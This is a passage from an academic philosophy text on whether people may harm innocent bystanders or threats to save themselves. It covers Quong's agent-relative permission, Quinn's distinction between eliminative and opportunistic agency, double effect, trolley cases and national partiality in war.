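A prerogative of this kind needs limits, or it would permit the killing in Seize. One limit concerns the number of people killed. Kamm thinks that when attackers are liable, we should consider them one at a time, comparing the wrong each threatens with what the defender would have to do to him. If Tom is liable, this method would seem to let Ruth kill any number of unconscious people falling towards her one after another. If these people keep their rights, their losses count together against her permission and would at some point outweigh her life. This is an advantage of Quong's view for anyone who doubts that Ruth may kill a hundred innocent people to save herself.

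Quong's most important limit is that Ruth may not use anyone as a means. He draws on Quinn's distinction between eliminative agency, which removes a difficulty that a person presents, and opportunistic agency, which takes advantage of the person's presence. When Ruth shoots Tom, she only keeps what she would have had without him. If she used a bystander as a shield against a bullet, she would gain something she could not have had without the bystander. In the Public Ethics Radio interview, Quong says this second kind of harm is much worse and the permission does not cover it. As Andrew Ross notes, Quong's case for killing innocent threats depends on this distinction. Concern for her own life gives Ruth an equally strong motive to shoot Tom and to use the bystander, so it cannot explain why she may do only one of them.

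The limit can also break the symmetry between Tom and Ruth. In the version where the sand would save him, Tom would survive if Ruth were not there, so he may shoot back. But if he needs her body to break his fall, he would die without her. If he killed her to stop her from firing, he would be protecting a benefit he could get only from her body. Quong's limit would seem to forbid this, even though Tom has as much to lose as Ruth.

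In 2009 Quong expressed the limit as a condition on infringing rights. A person may infringe someone's rights to defend what belongs to her if the infringement is proportionate and she could have kept what belongs to her if the other person and all his property had been absent. Steinhoff argues that this condition fails to identify when a person is being used. Suppose that Brian can kill someone only with Robert's revolver, and that the victim grabs Robert as a shield. The condition is met, because without Robert and his property there would be no revolver and no danger, yet the victim plainly uses Robert's body to stop the bullet.

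The condition also seems to permit killings that do not use the victim as a means. In another of Steinhoff's cases, a thief has stolen an oxygen tank that a woman needs to stay alive. He can escape with it only in an approaching taxi, and she can stop the taxi only by shooting the innocent driver. She would have kept her tank if the driver and his taxi had been absent, so she meets Quong's condition, but Steinhoff thinks the killing is clearly wrong. The same problem arises if we change Seize so that the drug has no owner and just one stranger is about to reach it. The woman would survive if he were absent, and both their lives are at stake. Quong has proposed further restrictions to protect bystanders, but according to the encyclopedia, agent-relative views still conflict with common judgements in many cases.

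It is also hard to restrict the permission to cases in which someone's life is at stake, because Quong's 2009 principle covers anything that belongs to the person, including her property. Steinhoff imagines a thief who is about to load Beatrice's heavy statue into Christine's boat, which he also intends to steal. The boat is worth as much as the statue. Beatrice can stop him only by blowing up the boat, without which he would have to leave the statue behind. The principle seems to permit the explosion, but most people would say that Beatrice may not destroy Christine's property to save her own.

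One could reply that destroying a life to save a life is proportionate, while destroying property to save equally valuable property is not. Steinhoff calls this ad hoc, and points out that we would expect stricter limits on killing people than on damaging boats. In the 2012 interview, Quong spoke more narrowly of a permission to avoid serious harm. That would exclude the statue, but the restriction needs a justification, because people's special concern for themselves extends beyond their lives to their careers and savings. This kind of concern gave the nephew a motive for killing his uncle.

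A possible justification is that morality cannot reasonably require people to give up their lives or limbs for strangers, but can require them to give up a statue. Steinhoff cites German law for the first claim, although in German law that claim is the reason necessity never justifies killing or maiming the innocent. A permission to harm based on this idea would be narrower than the permission to refuse help, since many people think we may refuse help to keep $10,000 or to avoid an evening's volunteering.

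The violinist case makes even this narrower permission difficult to maintain. The woman connected to him faces nine months of inconvenience, not death. If unplugging herself infringes his right to life, and only her own stake justifies it, then a person's stake can justify killing someone who has much more to lose. Ruth could then presumably shoot Tom to avoid nine months in bed with broken bones. Quong could avoid this result by saying that the violinist's right is weaker than Tom's because the violinist depends on the woman's body. But the weaker that right is, the less her permission to infringe it supports a permission to kill Tom.

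## Removing people who stand in the way, compared with using them

Quong's rule that Ruth may shoot Tom but not use a bystander as a shield comes from Quinn, who thought that removing a person is less objectionable than benefiting from his presence. If Quinn is right, perhaps someone who may not use other people for her own sake may still remove those who stand in her way. Whether she may depends on why removing people would be less objectionable than using them, and by how much.

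### Direct and indirect agency

According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm intended as a means is harder to justify than an equal harm only foreseen as a side effect. In the usual illustration, a tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Many people think that only the tactical bomber could be justified. But the doctrine does not excuse every side effect, because the good has to be proportionate to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor, who may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain.

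The doctrine of double effect is hard to apply when agents describe their intentions narrowly. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, illustrate this with a case of Foot's. A fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others. In another it is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him. If the party used a stick of dynamite they have with them, they could claim that they intended only to blast him out of the hole and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this was ridiculous, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him, but she saw that it would be hard to say how close is close enough. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Bennett raised it about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead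 until the war is over.

Quinn tries to avoid the problem by asking what the agent intends for the victim, whether or not she intends the harm. Harmful agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves someone in something because his involvement will further her purpose, and he is harmed at least partly as a result. Otherwise it is indirect. The terror bomber may not need the civilians to die, but his agency is direct because he needs his bombs to explode on them. The explorers' agency is also direct, because they need to blast the man out of the hole.

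Quinn holds that direct agency requires a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, but is not always wrong. He applies this rule only when the act would infringe one of the victim's rights regardless of what the agent intended. The intention then makes that right harder to override.

Quinn argues that direct agency involves what he calls a morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The tactical bomber presumes that his goal matters more than the civilians' lives, which is already questionable. The terror bomber also presumes that he may use the civilians to achieve his goal.

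Quinn then divides direct agency into two kinds, opportunistic and eliminative. Doctors who leave some patients untreated in order to study how a new disease develops act opportunistically, because they benefit from the patients' presence. A surgeon who crushes the skull of a fetus to save a woman in labour who would otherwise die acts eliminatively, because the presence of the fetus is the problem the surgeon wants to solve. Quinn considers opportunistic agency worse, and his account of the offensive presumption suggests why. The doctors' study depends on having the patients there, whereas the surgeon would be glad if nothing were in the way. But eliminative agency is still direct, so Quinn thinks it is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect.

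### Whether the agent would be better off without the victim

A simple test is to imagine the situation without the victim. *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants* (Walen 2017) discusses a version from Seth Lazar's book on civilians in war. Lazar says a killing is eliminative if the killer aims only at ends she could have achieved just as easily had the victim been absent. Three cases besides the cave show how the test works.

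In the bridge case, a woman is running from a murderer and can escape only across a narrow footbridge. A man is standing on it, and he will fall to his death if she crosses. In the shield case, a gunman fires at a woman, who pulls a bystander in front of her. In the settler case, a man wants to farm a valley where people already live, so he drives them out and kills those who resist.

| Case | How the agent would have fared if the victim had never existed |
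|---|---|
| Cave | Better. The explorers could have walked out. |
| Bridge | Better. The woman could have escaped without killing anyone. |
| Shield | Worse. The bullet would have hit her. |
| Settler | Better. He could have farmed the valley without a fight. |

The test distinguishes the shield case from the others, since only the woman with the shield needs her victim. But it does not distinguish removing someone from harming him as a side effect. Suppose the woman on the bridge has to shove the man over the edge to get past him. She then intends to move him, so her agency is direct. If the bridge merely sways as she runs and he loses his balance, she does not intend anything to happen to him, so her agency is indirect. The test gives the same result in both versions, because she would be better off in each if he had never existed.

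The test's result also depends on whether we imagine that the victim never existed or only that he is absent when the agent acts. Suppose the gunman came to kill the bystander and fired at the woman only because she was a witness. If the bystander had never existed, nobody would have fired at her, but she still uses his body when she pulls him in front of her. The test gives the right answer only if we imagine that the bullet has already been fired and the bystander is absent.

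The settler wants the inhabitants gone, but if they drained a marsh and planted orchards, he also profits from their work. Lazar thinks killings can be partly eliminative and partly opportunistic in this way, and he argues that intentionally killing civilians is usually more opportunistic than killing soldiers. Walen replies that such mixtures concern only the killer's motives, and he thinks a bad motive cannot make a justified act a serious wrong. If Walen is right, the settler's interest in the orchards matters less than whether his wish for an empty valley could justify anything.

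Most importantly, the test ignores what the agent is entitled to. The explorers and the settler would both be better off without the people in their way, but the explorers need to escape a flood, while the settler wants a valley where other people live.

### Removal and the problem of closeness

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition does not avoid the problem of closeness, and one of their examples involves removing someone. Jack wants to talk to Mary alone in the library, but Sam is there, so Jack gets him to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. On Quinn's definition, Jack's agency seems direct, because he got Sam to leave for his own purposes and Sam died as a result. But Jack's plan would have worked just as well if Sam had arrived safely, so Fischer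 and colleagues think he resembles the tactical bomber.

Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from exactly what was useful to the agent. Sam's absence was useful to Jack, but the journey to the coffeehouse killed him. But this reply would also help the terror bomber. He finds it useful for the civilians to seem dead, and his way of making them seem dead kills them. Quinn therefore still has to explain how closely the harm must be connected with what the agent wants.

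Removing people makes this especially difficult, because an agent who wants an empty place can usually empty it in several ways. Suppose the settler kills nobody but forces the inhabitants over the mountains in winter, knowing that many will freeze to death. He needs them to leave, and it makes no difference to him whether they survive. If harm counts as direct only when it comes from exactly what is useful to the agent, these deaths are only side effects, and agents could too easily escape the stricter requirement for direct agency.

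McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers a better definition. On his account, the agent must intend to affect or involve someone, and at least one of the intended effects must meet one of these conditions:

1. It is itself bad for the person.
2. It is bad for the person under another description, and the agent believes this.
3. The agent believes that it is enough to cause the person significant harm, or a high probability of such harm.

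Jack, the explorers and the settler who forces people over the mountains all meet the third condition. McMahan also avoids treating ordinary requests as direct harm. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to close the car windows in a storm, and lightning kills the uncle. The chance of this was one in a million, so the nephew's agency is not direct. But it is direct if he sent his uncle out hoping for lightning, because he intended to expose his uncle to the risk.

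The uncle has no right against his nephew's asking him to close the windows, so Quinn's rule does not apply even when the nephew hopes for lightning. McMahan thinks this is a mistake. Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, also defend a version of the doctrine based on an independent right, not one that depends on other rights. Quinn restricted his rule because of cases like jury duty, where a court intentionally involves someone in something that limits her freedom, but that is no objection to the summons. McMahan explains such cases by what he calls nullifiers, which cancel the usual objection to direct agency. He lists the victim's duty, consent and guilt.

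None of these nullifiers applies to someone innocently in the way. When a person uses a flamethrower to incapacitate a murderous attacker, McMahan thinks the attacker's guilt justifies it. Her wanting only to stop him does not help to justify it. McMahan finds the killing of innocent attackers puzzling because it is unclear what the nullifier would be. His definition thus explains why removing people counts as direct agency, but it gives no reason to treat removing them as less serious than using them.

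Another of Fischer and colleagues' examples suggests that the type of agency may matter less than Quinn thought. A bomb is about to destroy some valuable books. In one version, the agent sends Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, the agent moves the bomb to the far side of the library, where Mary happens to be working, and it kills her. Quinn would have to say that the second act is easier to justify, because Mary's involvement in it does not help the agent. Fischer and colleagues find this hard to believe.

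### Why using someone might be worse

Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, rejects Quinn's claim that direct agents must treat their victims as existing for the agents' purposes. Suppose a villain will kill ten children unless a man slaps the innocent woman next to him. He slaps her and then apologises. He has used her, but he need only think that saving the children overrides her right not to be slapped, not that she exists for his purposes or theirs. Steinhoff adds that asking a stranger the time is also using him, and there is nothing wrong with that. If anything, it might be worse to suffer a harm that serves no purpose, since people often say how terrible it is to die in vain.

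Reibetanz, in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the attitude Quinn finds offensive cannot be what makes an act wrong. In one example, a surgeon would be happy to kill a patient and give his organs to five others. The surgeon refrains because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague disapproves of such killings. His decision depends partly on the offensive attitude, but he is still right to leave the patient alone.

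These objections make it more attractive to explain the difference by how the victim's presence affects other people. Gerhard Øverland uses the term "moral obstacle" for an innocent person whose presence prevents someone from defending herself without harming him. Suppose a woman can stop an attacker only with a flamethrower, which will also kill an innocent man standing behind the attacker. If the man were not there, she could defend herself without harming anyone innocent. Øverland thinks it would be unfair for her alone to bear the burden of his presence, so the constraint against harming him is weaker than usual. But if she could stop the attacker only by shooting a man off a scaffold so that he landed on the attacker, the man would not be a moral obstacle, because she could not have defended herself without him.

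Øverland's definition excludes anyone who is a threat or a physical hindrance. The man on the swaying bridge is a moral obstacle, but a man whom the woman would have to shove aside is not, and neither is the man in the cave. The fairness argument could perhaps be extended to them, since their presence also endangers others, but it is harder to extend to the settler, who is not in danger. Even if a person should bear some of the harm, it does not follow that he may be made to bear all of it. If the woman escapes unhurt and the man dies, they have hardly shared the harm. Fairness might support making him risk a broken leg, but it is a weaker argument for killing him.

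Alec Walen's proposal is broader. He calls a person's claim "restricting" if respecting it would prevent an agent from doing something she could permissibly do if that person were absent. Walen thinks such claims are weaker because the person's presence burdens others, much as a factory's pollution does. The man in the cave and the man on the bridge both have restricting claims. The bystander in the shield case does not, because his absence would leave the woman without a shield.

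Steinhoff's main objection to both theories is a variant of the trolley case. An engineer can turn the trolley away from five people towards one man, but the switch works only because the man is there. His presence does not make the five worse off, since nobody could save them without him. Both theories therefore imply that he has as much protection against being killed as someone who could be pushed off a footbridge to stop the trolley. But most people who would turn an ordinary trolley would probably turn this one too. Øverland accepted that turning it would be wrong, but Steinhoff finds no argument for this in his work. Walen suggested that the engineer could treat the working switch as a given. Steinhoff replies that a bystander on the footbridge could also treat it as a given that a push in a certain place will stop the trolley, and ignore that it will do so by means of a man's body.

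Walen later revised his account to ask whether a person's claim limits an agent's use of what belongs to the agent or is otherwise available to her, which he calls her "toolkit". Other people's bodies and belongings are not part of it. Steinhoff responds with another case of Walen's, in which a man's weight on the side track keeps the trolley from continuing to a third track, where it would kill ten people. Walen accepts that the engineer may turn the trolley, but Steinhoff points out that the rescue depends on the man's body, which is not in the engineer's toolkit. He also suspects that Walen has only replaced the word "means" with "tools". He adds that if people need their property and bodies to pursue their own ends, it makes no difference to them whether someone destroys these as a means or as a side effect.

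A defender could say that the test is whether hitting the man contributes to the rescue, and that his weight on the track is useful before anything hits him. This reply would give the right answer in Steinhoff's cases, but it would also bring back the distinction between means and side effects that Øverland and Walen were trying to explain.

### Removing someone for a partial good

If removing people is less bad than using them despite these difficulties, then removing them takes less justification, but a person's own good may still not be enough. Lazar gives rough figures for killings justified as the lesser evil. An eliminative killing of one person might be permissible if it saved, say, four lives besides the killer's own. An opportunistic killing would have to save many more.

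On these figures, five explorers may blow up the man in the cave even if rescuers would otherwise save him, but an explorer trapped alone may not. If five lives justify an eliminative killing, she may use the dynamite only if she can give her own life at least five times its impartial weight. Killing the man is easier to justify if he would otherwise drown with the others, because he then has little left to lose. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, gives a similar explanation of why a traveller may shoot one villager when a soldier would otherwise execute that villager and nineteen others.

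The argument for removing people for a partial good needs another premise here. Quinn's distinction could lower the number of lives that a killing must save to be justified, but it does not give the agent's own life any extra weight. That weight would have to come from a prerogative that applies to harming as well as to refusing help. McMahan thinks our reason not to kill innocent people, unlike our reason not to let them die, is not easily overridden by what we ourselves would lose. If he is right, the lone explorer's life may count for little more than anyone else's, and she would have to leave the man alone.

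Someone who accepts selective weighing could say that what the agent stands to lose counts against a duty not to remove people but not against a duty not to use them. This is roughly Quong's position. But Quinn's claim that using people is worse than removing them does not establish it, since both acts can be wrong for the same person even if one is worse.

Even a fairly generous prerogative would not help the settler much. If killing requires five lives' worth of justification for each victim, and the farm is worth a twentieth of a life to him, he would have to give his own interests a hundred times their impartial weight to justify killing one person for it. A prerogative that strong would also permit the lone explorer to kill as many as twenty people to save herself.

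The inference is least plausible when the stakes are small. In Kagan's example, the nephew would have had nothing to inherit if his uncle had never existed, so the murder looks opportunistic. Suppose instead that the uncle has left his $10,000 to a niece, and that the nephew will inherit it only if she dies first. Killing her would be eliminative, because he would have been the heir if she had never existed. Sophie, the cellist who poisons a rival before an audition, also only wants him out of her way. Hardly anyone would think this makes the killing or the poisoning permissible, even if using the victims would have been worse still.

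### Whether the person has a right to be there

People who remove someone standing in their way often say they are taking only what they would have had if that person had been absent. The strength of this excuse depends on whether that person has a right to be there.

Suppose a hiker has fallen asleep in a farmer's field without permission, and the farmer wants to plant potatoes there. She may wake him and tell him to leave purely to favour her own interests, even if he would benefit more from sleeping than she would from planting an hour earlier. Her permission comes from owning the field and requires no prerogative to harm anyone. She plainly may not kill him if he is hard to wake, because he still has a right not to be killed even though he has no right to stay in the field.

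In an emergency, she may be permitted to impose more serious harms. If her house were on fire and the hiker had fainted in her doorway, she could presumably drag him out of the way even if this broke his arm. Kamm and Tadros's reasoning about Tom would explain this, but it covers only harms that the hiker would have to accept to get out of the way himself, and those harms presumably do not include death.

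The man on a public footbridge is in a stronger position than the hiker. He has as much right to be there as the woman running towards him, and she has no right to an empty bridge. If he could easily step aside, he ought to, just as he ought to throw a rope to someone drowning. But if he cannot get off in time, he seems to do no wrong by staying. The same is true of the man in the cave, who was using a common exit when he got stuck. Anyone who thinks a lone person may kill either man to save herself has to appeal to the special weight of her own life, because she has no better claim to the space.

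The people in the valley have the strongest position, assuming the valley is theirs. The settler could have farmed there if they had never existed, but that comparison leaves out the right he is violating. Walen's original test has the same flaw, since it implies that the inhabitants' claims are weaker because they prevent the settler from doing something he could permissibly do in an empty valley. Despite Steinhoff's objections, Walen's revised version gives a better answer here. The valley is not in the settler's toolkit, so the inhabitants' claims keep their full strength.

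Quinn's theory does not favour the settler either. The inhabitants have a right to stay whatever he intends, and that right is harder to override when he deliberately removes them to get their land than if he had flooded their homes as a side effect of building a dam. If he were starving and had no other land to farm, his need could justify taking part of the valley that the inhabitants could easily spare, as with Bob and Victor's car, but it would not justify killing them.

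## Side-effect harm to others when the good pursued is one's own

A settler who dams a river to water his farm may flood a village as a side effect. Even if the doctrine of double effect makes this easier to justify than driving the villagers out, the good he achieves must still be large enough to justify the harm. Philosophers call this the proportionality condition.

The condition seems to give less weight to deaths that result from preventing a rescue than to deaths that someone causes by killing. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, compares two ways of stopping a murderer. In the first, the victim can save himself only with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, and McMahan thinks he may not throw it. In the second, the victim can kill the murderer without hurting anyone else, but the murderer is a surgeon who was going to save two patients the next day with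 operations nobody else can perform. McMahan thinks the victim may kill him, although two innocent people will die in this case too.

In both examples, the good at stake is the victim's own survival. That evidently doesn't justify killing two bystanders with a grenade, but it remains unsettled how much weight he may give his own survival.

### How much one's own life counts

Nora is alone on a track with a trolley heading towards her. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill Leo, a bystander. Assume that someone may turn a trolley onto one person only if this saves at least five. Nora's survival could count for nothing, for as much as anyone else's, or for more.

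If Nora's own life counted for nothing in her decision, she would sometimes have to die where a stranger could permissibly save her. Suppose four other people are on the track with her. A passer-by may turn the trolley to save all five, but Nora could count only four lives against Leo's, so she could not permissibly turn it herself. It is hard to see why being in danger herself should weaken her case.

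If her life counts for as much as anyone else's, she may turn the trolley when the four others are with her but not when she is alone. A neutral passer-by may not turn it for her in that case either. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, thinks a bystander should not even toss a coin to decide whether to turn a trolley away from Joe and towards Jim.

Nora may turn the trolley to save herself alone only if her life counts for at least as much as five other lives. If it counts for ten, she may turn the trolley towards two people but not three. But if killing someone with a bomb were permissible only when it saved at least twenty people, she could not blow up the trolley when a fragment would kill Leo, even if her life counted for ten.

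### The trolley and the bomb

In the bomb case, Nora has no switch, but she can throw a bomb that will destroy the trolley and kill Leo, who is standing nearby. The permission to save oneself from serious harm that Quong defends in the Carnegie Council interview seems to cover throwing the bomb as well as flipping the switch. His ban on using people doesn't rule out either act, since Nora could save herself just as well if Leo were somewhere else.

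The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Kamm with Quong as a defender of selective weighing, but in her lectures Kamm rejects using the bomb and leaves the switch case undecided. She starts with what she thinks a person in danger may do. If the trolley is heading for a man with five people behind him on the track, he may duck or run, although it will then kill all five. He has no duty to stay there to protect them. He may also hold up a shield that will deflect the trolley onto five others, or move to safe ground where his presence will cause a fatal rockslide. If he can cure himself of organ failure by harmless means, he may do so even though his normal breathing will then move deadly germs towards five people.

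Pushing the trolley away looks similar, because the trolley's moving elsewhere is the same event as his being safe from it. One could object that pushing it means deliberately doing something to it, as throwing a bomb does. Kamm replies that this objection overlooks the difference between acting on the thing that threatens him and acting on something else. She does not settle the matter, but her reasoning favours letting him push the trolley.

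The bomb is a separate device that makes him safe by stopping the trolley, and it kills someone directly. Kamm thinks it would be wrong even for five people to save themselves with a bomb that will kill one. So her objection doesn't depend on how much weight Nora may give her own life.

She suggests that a principle for such cases would have two parts. One distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable ways of causing harm and applies to people in danger as well as to bystanders. The other requires the good to be greater than the harm and applies only to people who have to be impartial. A man saving himself must have something important at stake, but he need not save more people than he kills. The second part explains why a neutral bystander may not give him the shield if it will send the trolley towards five people.

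It also gives proportionality very little role. If the man may deflect the trolley onto five others, it is unclear why he may not deflect it onto fifty, and Kamm does not say how many would be too many. A view that gives his life a fixed extra weight at least limits how many others he may harm.

### Objections to preferring oneself

McMahan argues that a permission to kill nonliable people for one's own sake would allow too much. In one of his examples, a fleeing woman can make a man fall from a narrow bridge either by running across it or by shaking him off before she crosses. She does not seem to use him in either case, so Quong's ban on using people would not protect him. Yet few people think she may do either.

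Quong replies that the bridge has room for only one person. Since the man got there first, the woman would be taking a space he has a prior claim to, and Quong counts this as a way of using him. McMahan agrees that taking what belongs to someone can be a way of using them, as when one patient seizes another's medicine, but he doubts that anyone has a comparable claim to part of a public bridge. Quong's reply also makes the trolley case harder for Quong, because if running onto the bridge uses the man's space, sending a trolley down the track where Leo is standing may use Leo's space.

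McMahan also argues from the number of people killed. Defenders of the permission think that five people may deliberately kill five nonliable people who threaten them. If harm as a side effect is much easier to justify than deliberate harm, the same five people should be permitted to save themselves in a way that kills six or more bystanders as a side effect, but hardly anyone accepts this.

A defender could answer that killing people who pose the danger is easier to justify, even if they are not liable. That would explain why the permission to kill them does not extend to six bystanders, but it would also weaken the case for killing Leo, who is a bystander too.

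### Making someone else pay

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson rejected her earlier view that a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. Her objection applies even though the bystander acts for other people's sake. Kamm reports that Thomson changed her mind after considering a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson argued that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can bear the loss it requires, may not impose that loss on another person. Since the bystander has no duty to give up his life, he may let the five die, but he may not kill the other man to save them.

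A bystander usually cannot turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson thought this made no difference, because someone who would refuse to turn it onto himself if he could should not turn it onto another person. If she is right, there is no trolley problem left to solve, according to a summary from Oxford University Press.

Thomson also gave an argument that does not depend on what the bystander would be willing to do. The man on the side track has no duty to die for the five and has not agreed to, so a bystander may not take his life for their sake. She made an exception for the trolley driver, because he would be killing the five himself if he did not turn the trolley.

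Both arguments seem to count against Nora turning the trolley. If she does, she survives but Leo dies, and he is no more obliged to die for her than the man on the side track is to die for five strangers.

Kamm replies that people may often impose costs that they need not accept themselves. A witness may give evidence that convicts someone else, even if she would not have to testify against herself. A man who needs his life preserver may keep it while five strangers drown. If he doesn't need it, he may throw it to the five and let another person drown, although that person has not agreed to die for them. Thomson could say that the man only lets this person die. Kamm accepts that the difference between killing and letting die matters, but points out that Thomson's arguments are too broad to depend on it.

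McMahan also thinks that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself may turn it onto the other man instead, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* likewise concludes that Thomson's later view is mistaken. But these replies support the bystander's case more than Nora's. Kamm shows that someone's unwillingness to bear a burden need not defeat an independent reason for imposing it on another person. In the ordinary trolley case, that reason is saving five lives, but Nora would still have to show that saving her own life is reason enough.

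### Saving one's own people in war

Governments at war can face a version of Nora's choice on behalf of their citizens. Suppose an enemy battery is about to kill ten civilians in a country fighting a just war. The country's air force can destroy the battery, but the explosion will kill some villagers in a neutral country nearby. Assume again that impartial agents must save at least five people for each one they kill. An impartial air force may then kill at most two villagers to save the ten civilians.

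Thomas Hurka thinks that a government may give its own citizens' lives some extra weight, but also that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. Suppose that, without the extra weight, the air force would have to save five people for each villager it kills. If each citizen's life counts double, the ten citizens count as twenty and the air force may kill four villagers. If each counted for five, the extra weight would exactly cancel the stronger duty not to kill, and the air force could kill ten.

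McMahan accepts some partiality towards compatriots but sets limits on it. He holds that what we would lose does not easily override our reason not to kill innocent people, which suggests a strict limit here. If the ten citizens get no extra weight for being compatriots, the air force may kill no more than two villagers, the same limit that a neutral air force would face.

Lazar argues from associative duties, the special duties people have to family, friends and others with whom they share valuable relationships. He thinks the duty to protect these people from the harms of war can override the right to life of some people who are not liable to be killed, and that soldiers can act on this duty on behalf of their community. If the duty made each citizen's life count for three, the air force could permissibly kill six villagers.

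| Approach | What the ten citizens count as | Most villagers the air force may kill |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on partiality, as McMahan's view suggests | 10 | 2 |
| Hurka, if each citizen counts double | 20 | 4 |
| Lazar, if associative duties make each count for three | 30 | 6 |

The multipliers are invented, and with different ones Hurka's approach could permit more deaths than Lazar's. Unlike Hurka's, the extra weight in Lazar's argument depends on the relationships people actually have, which vary a great deal among citizens of the same country. Lazar also appeals to a duty, so a soldier might do wrong by failing to protect his community, whereas a government that only has a permission to favour its citizens may decline to use it.

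It is also unclear whether special ties count as much in favour of killing as in favour of helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent whose duty to benefit her child is five times as strong as her duty to benefit a stranger. This difference could explain why she may save her child instead of several strangers. But she may kill a stranger as a side effect of saving her child only if the tie also counts against her duty not to kill, which is what the critics of self-preference deny in Nora's case.

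Still, an argument against Nora need not apply to her parents. McMahan separates a person's permission to favour herself from a permission based on a special relationship, because being someone's parent is different from being that person. He allows that the second kind of permission could exist even if the first did not.

Kamm suggests that a country may be permitted to impose costs on enemy civilians that it would not and need not impose on its own civilians. She connects this with the general point that people may impose some costs on others that they need not accept themselves. But a country probably has less room to favour its soldiers. McMahan cites an American military manual, according to which soldiers in combat must often accept some risk to protect noncombatants, though not so much that they fail in their mission or lose their lives.

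### Whether the victims may fight back

McMahan examines the villagers' position in a case that does not involve national partiality. Five tactical bombers in a just war are about to destroy a target to save 100 foreign civilians, who are strangers to them. Debris will kill the five inhabitants of a village across the border. The bombers have a lesser-evil justification because they would save twenty people for each one they killed. The villagers could shoot down their plane with an anti-aircraft weapon.

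McMahan first considers whether the villagers may stop the mission harmlessly by jamming the bomb doors. He thinks they may, because they have no duty to give their lives for the 100 civilians, and jamming the doors would only prevent the civilians' rescue. If enough civilians were in danger, the villagers would have to let the bombing go ahead. A neutral stranger may not jam the doors, so the villagers' permission is agent-relative. McMahan accepts that people may sometimes prevent the rescue of many others to save themselves, although he does not think they may kill that many people to do so.

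Shooting down the plane would kill five people, and McMahan denies that they are liable to be killed. If they were, neutral strangers would also be permitted to shoot them down, and apparently so would the enemy soldiers whose attack on the civilians made the bombing necessary. He also denies that the villagers' own stake justifies shooting, because the same justification would permit people to kill bystanders. He does not regard his arguments as decisive, and reports that most people he has discussed the case with think the villagers may shoot.

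McMahan also mentions the Winter War, in which the Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory to help defend Leningrad and offered Finland a larger area in exchange. He supposes for the sake of argument that the Finns were permitted to refuse but that the Soviets had a lesser-evil justification for trying to take the land. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were right to fight. This is weak evidence that people may resist justified attackers, because probably few of them thought the Soviet attack was justified.

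Kamm is more sympathetic to victims. She thinks that people may resist even an act they recognise as permissible, and that a man may send a trolley back towards the person who turned it onto him. McMahan agrees about a similar trolley case, but this does not show that the villagers may kill the bombers before they drop anything.

He therefore asks what the villagers may do once the bombers have hit the target and the debris is on its way. They could fly the plane into the debris by remote control, using the plane as a shield. They could set off an explosion that would deflect the debris but also destroy the plane, or they could deflect the debris so that it hits the plane. McMahan rejects the first option and, on balance, the second, but he is unsure about the third. The case for it is stronger if soldiers have a professional duty to bear the burdens of their missions themselves.

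McMahan's conclusions do not carry over easily to an air force that kills six villagers to save ten of its own citizens. He emphasises that the tactical bombers act on impartial moral reasons, while the villagers would act on self-interest. An air force that relies on partiality lacks this advantage, since the villagers can be partial to themselves too. If partiality can justify the bombing, it is difficult to deny the villagers a similar permission to shoot back, which would put the two sides in much the same position as Tom and Ruth.

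### New threats, redirected threats and small risks

The arguments for self-preference are strongest when someone redirects a danger that already exists. McMahan suggests that redirecting a threat away from oneself may fall morally between failing to save someone and killing in other ways. He thinks it plausible, though he is uncertain, that five people are permitted to save themselves by turning a trolley onto five others. But he thinks it would be wrong for them to use a bomb that would kill five bystanders, even if they had no other way to save themselves.

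Kamm thinks people may sometimes create a new threat. The man whose breathing moves deadly germs creates one, and she thinks he may still breathe. Five patients may also release a gas that cures them if the gas is harmless but changes the air currents and moves germs towards someone else. They may not release it if the gas itself will kill that person. Her reasoning therefore supports the woman in the gas-filled room more than Nora with her bomb, because the woman is only moving away gas that already threatened her.

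None of this justifies a settler who builds a dam just to improve his farm. Quong requires that the agent face a serious harm, and Kamm requires an important good. But people impose small risks on many others for much less. Someone who drives to a restaurant exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death for a meal. She may not turn a trolley onto one of them for that reason, so her permission to drive must have a different basis.

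According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong argues that pedestrians have no right that careful drivers stay at home, because letting people drive carefully is beneficial overall. A careful driver therefore infringes nobody's rights by setting out, and does not need a prerogative to harm others to justify the trip.

This argument concerns a practice that is good on the whole, so it does not cover every risk that someone finds profitable. Suppose a factory owner releases a chemical that gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. He should expect about ten deaths. If he alone benefits from the factory, he cannot appeal to the benefits of a general practice, nor can he appeal to the arguments about Nora, because his life is not at stake. Quong's reasoning might support him if the factory's products were valuable enough to make the practice good overall.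 But the people exposed could all be outsiders who never receive those products. Unlike these outsiders, many pedestrians share in the benefits of driving, because they also drive or depend on people who do.

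## Declining to create, taking resources, and displacing those already there

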